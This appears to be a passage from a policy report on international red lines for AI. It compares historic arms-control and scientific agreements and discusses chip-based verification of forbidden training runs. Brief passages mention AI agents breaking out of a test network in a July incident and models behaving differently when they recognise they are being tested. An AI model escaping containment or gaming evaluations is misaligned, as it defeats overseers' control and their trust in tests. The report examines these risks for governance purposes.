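On the whole, the tests based on conduct indicate a breach and the tests based on damage do not. Suppose only one in 50 such break-ins does serious damage. A regulator that could act only after serious damage would have to let an average of 49 other break-ins pass first. But a developer that expects a huge fine for a harmless break-in has a reason to keep quiet about it. A sensible rule might require a report and an investigation whenever the conduct occurs, and reserve the heaviest penalties for serious damage or concealment.

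### What inspectors would need to check

Participants in London warned that red lines could be "purely symbolic" if nobody had the technical means to verify them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain what those means might be if governments had the political will to use them. They consider three tasks: finding the chips used for AI, checking that known chips are not being used for a forbidden training run, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine.

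Inspectors could start on the first task immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would be to verify each chip's rough location by timing its responses to signals from servers around the world. But a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so manufacturers would first have to make chips more secure.

For the second task, a data centre could account for how its chips spend their time. An invented example shows how this would work:

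- A forbidden run takes 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 69 million chip-hours.
- A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.
- If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, 7.2 million are left each month. The owner could hide the forbidden run in about ten months.
- If inspectors can account for 99 per cent, hiding the run would take about eight years.

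Accounting for 90 per cent would only delay a cheating owner who was willing to wait. The owner could also spread the run across several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones.

The third task matters most for limits on capabilities and behaviour. Inspectors need to know they are testing the model the developer actually uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets. Secure areas on some chips can run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. This might eventually answer Chatham House's point that China cannot accept checks that expose model weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. Until then, governments would have to rely more on physical inspections,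 interviews and whistleblowers.

None of the work on chips would have detected the July break-in, because the chips were where they should have been and the agents were running in tests that OpenAI had chosen to run. Inspectors would have needed access to records of what the agents were doing, or a rule requiring the company to tell them.

A genuine test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from American and Chinese developers, prioritises developing evaluations that still work when a model does this. It also calls for methods to verify oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. If one model checks another and a third summarises the results, the engineer who signs the report may not know whether the checks were reliable.

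For biological and chemical weapons, they ask for more uplift studies and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why researchers need both. Everyone is free to interpret its result of 1.42 as they like until there is a threshold to compare it with, and applying a threshold requires a measurement like this one.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts met to work out how to calculate such risks. The experts noted that records of past incidents are patchy and often don't show whether AI made a difference. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks would succeed without it, so they may have to recruit people for trials to get a baseline.

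Experts can reach contradictory answers from the same good data because they have not agreed on how to combine them. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker with AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If anyone who completes the first step always completes the rest, it is 50 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, an analyst who made the first assumption would approve the model, and one who made the second would reject it. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

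Some harms need common standards and wider use of existing methods more than they need new research. According to the Singapore Consensus, the science for preventing child sexual abuse images is fairly mature, and the main gaps are in common standards, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. The contributors also think developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. The UN panel's brief on the July break-in, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A government could set minimum standards for all four now, because an inspector can check whether a test network is sealed off without first deciding what counts as loss of control.

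## How other fields agreed on the worst acts, and where they failed

Governments and scientists have had to pick out the worst acts in other fields too, often with poor evidence and a useful technology at stake. They reached agreement on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, substances that destroy the ozone layer, and experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms). They failed to do so on terrorism and human cloning, although almost every government said it opposed bombing civilians and cloning babies.

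Explanations of why some agreements succeeded often rely on four conditions: the harm is visible, states lose little by giving up what is banned, the definition excludes legitimate uses, and someone can check compliance. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof includes a version of each among twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Yet of the agreements below, only the 1993 chemical weapons treaty clearly met all four.

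### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million more, but experts did not agree that it was the worst way to fight. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) reports that in 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers called gas fundamentally cruel, but no more so than certain other methods if armies used it only against combatants. Public disgust did more than any ranking of harms to keep the subject on the agenda.

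The first attempt at a new ban was a treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922. It prohibited gas in war but also set rules for submarines. France objected to the submarine rules and refused to ratify the treaty, so the ban on gas never took effect.

Three years later, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) explains why delegates rejected it. Scientists told them that peaceful industries used all the necessary materials every day, and that a factory could switch to making weapons almost overnight. Delegates also worried that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one. The conference instead prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. A century later, Renata Dwan heard developing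 countries voice a suspicion about AI safety similar to the delegates' worry about the export ban.

The Geneva Protocol does not restrict making or storing the weapons it covers, and it has no inspections. Its members made promises only to one another, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that this made it in effect a no-first-use agreement. Governments kept arming, and the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme peaked just before the Second World War. Iraq had belonged to the Protocol for half a century when it used gas against Iran in the 1980s.

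The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production and possession as well. Agreement required two large concessions. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections on its own territory, which it had long resisted. In 1991 the United States gave up its plan to keep the right to retaliate with gas.

The negotiators dealt with the problem that had defeated the export ban by defining a weapon by its purpose. In the text that NTI (1993) reproduces, the main definition has three parts:

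1. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.
2. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement.
3. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose.

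Chlorine is therefore lawful in a tank at a waterworks but counts as a weapon in a bomb. A defence laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but fifty tonnes would be hard to justify for that purpose.

Inspectors cannot read intentions, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals. The negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The lists show inspectors where to look, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex that the Parliament of Canada published.

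Governments can amend the lists more easily than the treaty itself. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, the year after somebody used one in Salisbury, England. Attacking people with a Novichok was already illegal, because the definition covers any toxic chemical and not just the listed ones, so a chemist can't escape the ban by inventing something new. The amendment required governments to declare these agents and open the relevant sites to inspectors.

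The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on a crowd but bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. The exception for law enforcement can also be used to defend deadlier chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow with an anaesthetic gas that killed more than a hundred hostages, and Russia could defend this as law enforcement. Inspections did not stop every violation either. Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, but international investigators found that Syria had dropped chlorine on towns after it joined in 2013.

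Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons, because those prohibitions treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. The test of purpose also suits AI in one respect, since a model's knowledge of virology, like a tank of chlorine, has both good and bad uses.

But nobody has a test for a dangerous AI ability that is as simple as identifying chlorine in a sample. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can usually specify in advance how a nuclear plant might fail, but cannot do so for a general-purpose AI system. Nobody intends loss of control, so the test of purpose does not help with it. For example, a company whose agents escaped during a well-meant safety test would pass.

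### Blinding lasers and the price of giving something up

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that Sweden tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments still thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then spent years trying to change their minds.

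Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on laser weapons that could blind soldiers. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting reviewed battlefield injuries and compared the effects of different disabilities. The ICRC still had to interest people in a harm that had barely happened. In 1994 it published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which made the new harm easier to imagine.

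Events in 1995 helped the case for a treaty on blinding lasers. A Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could blind people a kilometre away. In January the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any new treaty on these weapons. Human Rights Watch exposed the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference in Vienna.

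The United States gave up fairly little by reversing its position. A Pentagon official told Arkin that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for deliberate blinding, and the army cancelled a programme that it had expected to cost $250 million. The weapons would also have spread quickly, and rich countries' soldiers would soon have been among the victims. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* cites the ICRC's warning that a blinding weapon would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

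Much of the trouble in Vienna came from the word "specifically" in the American draft, which banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The United States said this covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions, but France took "specifically" to mean exclusively, and Britain preferred "primarily". Under France's interpretation, a manufacturer could have made its weapon legal by giving it a second function. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text, which covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

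The delegates also had to define blindness, and some wanted a number so that everyone could tell whether a state had broken the rule. They chose 20/200 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what most people see at 200. An eye specialist objected that this scale measures blurring, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. The delegates kept the number because it was the only internationally recognised measure, and added a description in words. AI negotiators could likewise agree on an imperfect threshold instead of waiting for a perfect one.

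The protocol prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers, but not making them. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The text also allows incidental blinding by lasers that soldiers aim at optical equipment. Campaigners thought this made the ban almost worthless, since a laser aimed at a pair of binoculars does not damage the binoculars. Doswald-Beck answered that blinding the person using them would be deliberate, so the exception could not cover it.

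Still, the ban has held. lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 130 parties, and Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had ever used these weapons in armed conflict. However, according to Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995), the ICRC described an American soldier who lost his sight to a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 as one of the first known victims of such weapons.

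Human Rights Watch and Crootof disagree about whether the ban on blinding lasers is a model for other new technologies. They were arguing about autonomous weapons, but their reasons apply more widely. Human Rights Watch points out that armies kept their range-finders and targeting lasers, so a ban on one harmful application need not hold back the underlying technology. Crootof replies that the ban succeeded because armies could easily do without the weapon. They could still dazzle an enemy temporarily or kill him, and the protocol allows them to use a laser to kill.

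Crootof better explains why governments agreed. Her argument doesn't rule out a narrow ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, because most governments have already renounced those weapons. But it is a strong reason not to treat the laser ban as a precedent for banning the most capable models, which companies and armies want.

A writer in Just Security argues that rules aimed at one technology can also become obsolete as science advances, and gives the example of blindness, which doctors are learning to treat. Rules for AI could become obsolete sooner, because AI changes much faster than eye surgery.

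### Ozone and a list that could grow

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The main harm would be extra skin cancers decades later, and no patient could show that a particular spray can was responsible. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica. They had not yet proved what caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

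The first list had only five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption within about a decade and to freeze their halon consumption. The United States had wanted to phase out nearly all of these chemicals, while the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, had wanted little more than a freeze. DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986, partly because it expected stricter rules at home and wanted its foreign rivals to face limits too.

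The negotiators did not have to agree on which chemical was worst. They gave each one a weight for the damage it does to ozone and limited the weighted total. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 100 tonnes of CFC-115, with a weight of 0.6:

- Starting total: 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.6 = 160
- Limit after halving: 80
- One way to comply: 20 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 of CFC-115, because 20 + 60 = 80
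- Another way: 80 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-115

A government could therefore protect the uses it valued most. The signatories also agreed on two ways to change the rules. They could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that bound every member without new ratification, or add a chemical through an amendment that bound only the governments that ratified it. They used both as the evidence grew. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996, and the treaty now covers nearly a hundred substances.

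The first text didn't provide enough money for poorer countries. It gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out until governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the transition. The invented fund that made a weapons ban acceptable to an importing country was the same kind of bargain.

Governments report their own production figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

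Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees AI as a combination of earlier problems. He thinks that AI, like nuclear and biological weapons, might threaten human survival, and that limiting it, like protecting the environment, could mean giving up economic benefits. AI also depends on a few specialised suppliers, much as the CFC trade depended on a few chemical companies.

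Some AI proposals already have adjustable limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Its governing body could change both figures after the agreement took effect. As with the ozone rules, governments could start before they were sure of the right numbers.

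The comparison with CFCs fails in two important ways. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from them, whereas a developer that stops training frontier models has nothing equivalent to sell. Air sampling can also detect banned CFC emissions, but not a forbidden training run.

Finke also raises the problem of how a limit on AI would end. Nobody wants to bring CFCs back, but most supporters of a pause in AI development expect development to resume once it is safe. None of the nuclear, biological and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Rival governments might find those conditions as hard to agree on as the original limit.

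### Asilomar and a list that shrank

Biologists set a limit of this kind and later relaxed it. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as putting genes for toxins into bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, but the scientists were worried about what a modified microbe might do if it escaped.

About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They graded most experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk, rather than simply as safe or forbidden, and matched higher grades with stricter precautions. These included sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They deferred only a small group of experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

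Some of those present, including James Watson, opposed formal restrictions. Others probably came to accept them because the voluntary pause was still in force, politicians might write harsher rules if the scientists produced none, and the lawyers had warned the scientists that they could be liable for an accident.

The organisers kept biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement possible in less than four days. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to use the new techniques in biological weapons. It had signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections.

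The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies. Over the next few years scientists did thousands of experiments without the feared accidents, and the agency relaxed the rules until most of the work needed no special approval. The scientists in 1975 could not have known whether their fears were exaggerated, and a graded system let them correct any mistake without starting again.

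Some AI developers have copied this method. Anthropic, for example, modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. As in 1975, many of the people who want limits work in the field themselves and worry about harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

Most of the scientists at Asilomar depended on public grants and had little to sell, so they lost some time but little money, and a funder could enforce the rules. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have investors, customers and enormous bills for computing power, so an agreement among AI researchers would have much less effect unless their employers or governments adopted it.

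### Terrorism and a dispute over who is covered

Governments still haven't adopted the comprehensive UN convention against terrorism that India proposed in 1996, although the harm terrorism does is highly visible. They even came close to agreeing on the basic offence, which is unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage to intimidate a population or compel a government to act.

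The deadlock is over who is exempt. The draft leaves the conduct of "armed forces during an armed conflict" to the laws of war. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted to exempt all "parties" to a conflict and to mention foreign occupation, which would have exempted groups fighting an occupying army. Other governments refused. Governments also disagreed about how far to exempt the official activities of a state's own forces.

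Suppose a member of an armed group bombs a police station in occupied territory. Under the wider exemption, the laws of war would decide whether this was a crime, but under the narrower one it could be terrorism. The dispute is about whether some people who use violence have a just cause, so better evidence about bombings would not settle it.

Governments have had much more success agreeing on separate acts. They have treaties on hijacking (1970), hostage-taking (1979), terrorist bombings (1997), terrorist financing (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005). The financing treaty even contains a working definition of terrorist violence against civilians, though only for the purposes of that treaty. Countries can therefore prosecute much terrorism without agreeing on a general definition of it.

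Manipulation is the AI harm most likely to divide governments the way terrorism has, since they disagree about whose propaganda counts as manipulation much as they disagree about whose fighters count as terrorists. A treaty against AI systems that pretend to be human would have a better chance, because it names a specific act. AI limits have one advantage over definitions of terrorism, because a rule that no model may explain how to make a pathogen does not classify any government's allies as criminals.

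### Cloning and the refusal of a narrow ban

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Four years later, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning (creating a cloned baby). Hardly any government wanted to defend the practice, and nobody had an industry to protect. Judged by three of the four conditions, agreement should have been easy.

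The dispute was about cloning for research. Scientists hoped to clone human embryos for their stem cells and destroy them within days, without implanting them. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted to ban this too, because they regarded it as the destruction of human life. They also feared that a ban on cloned babies alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about research.

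Neither side gave way, and in 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty. The vote was 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. The declaration calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. Britain, China, France and India voted against the declaration, and Britain continued to license cloning research.

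Many countries have since banned reproductive cloning on their own, and nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby. The lack of a treaty may have done little harm so far, but a clinic in a country without a ban could still try to clone a baby.

The problem was partly technical, since research and reproductive cloning begin in the same way. But implantation of the embryo in a womb offered a workable dividing line. The side that wanted a total ban understood this line but did not accept that everything before it was legitimate.

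AI campaigners could split in the same way. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Someone who thinks the whole race to build it is intolerable might see a treaty against AI-designed pathogens as permission for everything else.

There is reason to hope they would sign it anyway. Opponents of research cloning thought destroying an embryo was wrong in itself, so a partial ban gave them little of what they wanted. Most people who want to halt superintelligence fear its consequences, which a partial limit might reduce. Scher and colleagues themselves propose building up to their full agreement in stages, and accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

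### Testing the four conditions

The table separates the two chemical weapons agreements, because governments met different conditions in 1925 and 1993.

| Case | Visible harm | Little lost by giving it up | Definition spares legitimate uses | Way to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1925 | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Ban on use in war |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Mostly, by then | Yes | Yes | Ban on the weapons themselves |
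| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Hardly | Yes | Yes | No | Ban on use and transfer |
| Ozone, 1987 | Hardly | Uncertain at first | Yes | Yes | Cuts, then a phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | No | Mostly | Yes | Only through funders | Graded rules, later relaxed |
| Terrorism, since 1996 | Yes | No | Disputed | Partly, through courts | No general treaty |
| Human cloning, 2005 | No | Yes for babies, no for research | Disputed | Partly, through clinics | Non-binding declaration |

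Visible harm is the weakest of the four. Agreement on lasers, ozone and recombinant DNA came before most people could see any damage, while terrorism caused visible damage without producing agreement. The three early agreements should encourage anyone who believes that governments will limit AI only after a disaster. But each relied on a persuasive substitute for a disaster, such as a photograph from an earlier war, a chemist's calculation or a warning from the people doing the experiments.

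The second condition, that countries lose little by giving up the act, fits these cases better but isn't essential. In 1925 many governments agreed not to use gas in war even though they thought it too useful to abandon, but only because they could keep their stocks. The ozone negotiators accepted cuts before they knew what the substitutes would cost. Nor is the condition enough to produce agreement, since countries would have lost almost nothing by giving up cloned babies and still failed to agree on a treaty banning them.

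Governments can also agree on a ban without a way to check compliance. They did so for gas in 1925 and blinding lasers in 1995, and in Vienna they agreed faster because they left out the part that needed inspections. Checking matters more for whether governments keep to the agreement afterwards. The laser ban has held without inspectors because few armies wanted the weapon, but the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and broke the treaty against them, which had no way to check compliance either. The example of Alder and Birch led to the same conclusion.

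Finke suggests that the political will for inspections depends on how frightened leaders are. He thinks governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was a real and unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. If Finke is right, negotiators who cannot get AI inspections today may have more success when the same governments are more worried.

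The third condition fits the cases best. Every agreement in the table spared most of the uses that its parties considered legitimate, and in both failures the parties could not agree on which uses were legitimate. The Geneva Protocol comes closest to an exception, because governments argued for decades about whether it covered tear gas. The condition needs rewording, though, because the cloning negotiations had a definition that would have spared research, but the parties did not agree that research should be spared.

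Seven rows are too few to prove a rule, and they come from famous cases sorted with hindsight. One could also object that "the parties agreed on what was legitimate" is close to saying that they agreed. The condition is still useful because negotiators can find out early whether it holds. At a preparatory meeting on lasers, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke approved of a ban on using lasers to blind, and many of them stressed that armies must keep their range-finders, so the outline of a deal was already visible. No similar outline emerged in thirty years of talks on terrorism.

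The cases also suggest keeping each prohibition separate from the others. The gas ban of 1922 failed because France objected to rules on submarines in the same treaty, and supporters of a total cloning ban blocked a partial one. At the 1995 conference in Vienna, the talks on landmines, its main subject, broke down, but the laser ban survived because it was a separate protocol.

By these standards, AI assistance with biological weapons is the most promising candidate, if governments can agree on how much vaccine research to protect. Cyberattacks are a poor candidate because many governments regard their own hacking as legitimate. Loss of control is harder to place. No government wants it, as with damage to the ozone layer, but the ozone negotiators had a list of eight chemicals to start from, and nobody has yet written an equivalent list for AI.

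## Where disagreement is likely to persist

Better evidence would not have ended the talks on terrorism or human cloning, because the two sides disagreed about which acts were legitimate. Some disputes over AI are similar, while research or a well-designed bargain could settle others. They have three main causes:

- Uncertain facts: governments want the same thing but expect different results from a rule. New evidence can remove this cause.
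- Conflicting interests: they accept the same facts, but one would lose more from the rule. Evidence helps only if it shows somebody that they have misjudged their own interests. Otherwise it takes a payment, an inspection or a matching sacrifice.
- Different values: they would still disagree if the facts were certain and nobody stood to lose anything. Evidence cannot remove this cause, though people with different values may support the same narrow rule for different reasons.

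One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or values is to ask an official to assume that the other side is right about the facts. If she changes her mind, the dispute was about facts. If she doesn't, and there is nothing she would accept in exchange for agreeing, it is probably about values.

Officials don't always answer honestly. A government that wants to keep a weapon can say the question needs more study, which makes a conflict of interest look like uncertainty about facts.

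### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from a UN group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 2013 to start discussing these weapons and set up the expert group in 2016. The group met every year without starting negotiations on a binding text, although most states wanted one (Events in Focus, 2026).

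In 2019 the members agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. Two years later the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). It was still telling Breaking Defense (2023) that this was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement. Later in 2023 the members asked the experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be law.

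The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. To reach consensus, they accepted cuts that Russia, the United States and others insisted on, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The cuts removed references to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and whether a system is predictable and reliable.

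The members then met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia delayed the agenda by objecting to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, joining the debate. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes three main proposals. The chair wanted two years to negotiate a binding protocol, the United States wanted five years to write a non-binding text, and Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal form open.

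Early on 21 November, the members accepted the chair's two-year period and left the legal form open, as the Europeans wanted. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They hope to reach an accord by 2028.

The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. That is why support for a treaty has had so little effect. The published counts of supporters vary because they measure different things:

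| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | An October 2026 UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, by the campaigners' count |
| Nearly 100 | Quick adoption of binding rules, around the Geneva meeting |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations, as of September 2026 |
| 7 | A formal proposal in Geneva to start negotiating |

The figure of nearly 100 comes from Mother Jones. Only five states voted against the October resolution: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China and eight others abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

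A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little if the countries whose armies are most likely to use them did not join, and those countries are more willing to negotiate where nobody can outvote them. The consensus rule gives them that protection, but it also lets a government that wants no treaty keep the talks going indefinitely.

### What counts as human control

Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". The experts' draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

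A commander might release fifty drones to find and destroy tanks in an area ten kilometres square over the next two hours, with nobody approving each strike. Under the draft, these are still autonomous weapons, even though she chose the kind of target, the place and the time. The draft would have states keep control by limiting the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and by making sure somebody can switch the drones off in time. The commander could therefore comply without seeing what the drones hit.

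Turkey accepted the experts' text but put its own interpretation on record. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, its delegate said that the references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) raises the opposite concern about the same passages, that the focus on obeying existing law will make human control seem less important in its own right.

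The experts made progress on another definition. Their chair said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. This avoids the argument in Vienna in 1995 over what a laser was "specifically designed" to do. By 2024 even the United States, which had thought a working definition unnecessary, accepted in a government submission that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion was causing disagreement about the outcome.

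### The reasons each side gives

The United States makes a serious case against a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it argues that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians and that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It adds that governments can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that ratified it. In 2023, the State Department was concerned that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it.

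Russia says existing humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. Vadim Kozyulin, an expert at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Kommersant that Russia also fears a treaty would cover highly automated weapons that armies already have, and wants to agree on its scope before setting a deadline. He said Israel argues that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, because lawfulness also depends on the conditions of its use and the part people play.

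Supporters of a treaty answer some of these points with factual claims. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and that existing law doesn't adequately address their specific risks. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, adds that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some of these weapons.

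The ICRC's main objection is to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions, however well the weapons work. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology" (KPBS, *Killer robots*, 2026).

Suppose careful trials showed that human-guided strikes kill six civilians per hundred attacks and autonomous strikes kill three. An official who opposed autonomous weapons because they make mistakes should then support them. Hinds presumably would still oppose them, at least those aimed at people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The case for banning unpredictable weapons rests mostly on facts, so governments that reject the moral argument could still accept it.

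Such trials would be hard to run. Armies seldom publish their results, and a drone that recognises tanks in a desert may fail in a town. People even disagree about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says Russia has reportedly used such drones in Ukraine, while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence of it yet. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Many drones in that war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, but they are arguably not fully autonomous if the operator has already picked the target.

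States' interests matter too. A treaty that only restated existing law would require Russia and the United States to change very little, so their resistance suggests that they expect to give something up. A possible bargain would ban unpredictable weapons, explicitly protect existing defences such as anti-missile systems, and leave weapons aimed at people for a separate protocol. Campaigners would dislike it because weapons aimed at people are the ones they most want to ban.

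Supporters could also proceed without the opponents' agreement. Under Article 8 of the convention, the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members, at least 65, agree to one. Stop Killer Robots counted 70 members in favour of negotiations, a figure Human Rights Watch cited in September, so supporters may already have the votes. They could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with landmines after the talks in Vienna failed. Those governments had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. Five countries that border Russia had left the treaty by early 2026 because they feared an invasion.

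In August, Stop Killer Robots said that starting negotiations had "never been more feasible". After the Geneva meeting, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said only that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A treaty by 2028 that includes the United States and Russia looks unlikely. One without them is more plausible and might still make autonomous weapons harder to sell.

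### Face recognition as ordinary policing

The European Union's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only in exceptional cases, such as a kidnapping or an imminent terrorist attack. The rules are looser for searching recorded footage, and the Act does not cover national security.

China's 2021 privacy law, by contrast, permits cameras that identify people in public places when public security requires them, provided there are clear signs. It restricts other uses of the images. Police don't need an emergency to use the cameras or a judge's approval before a search.

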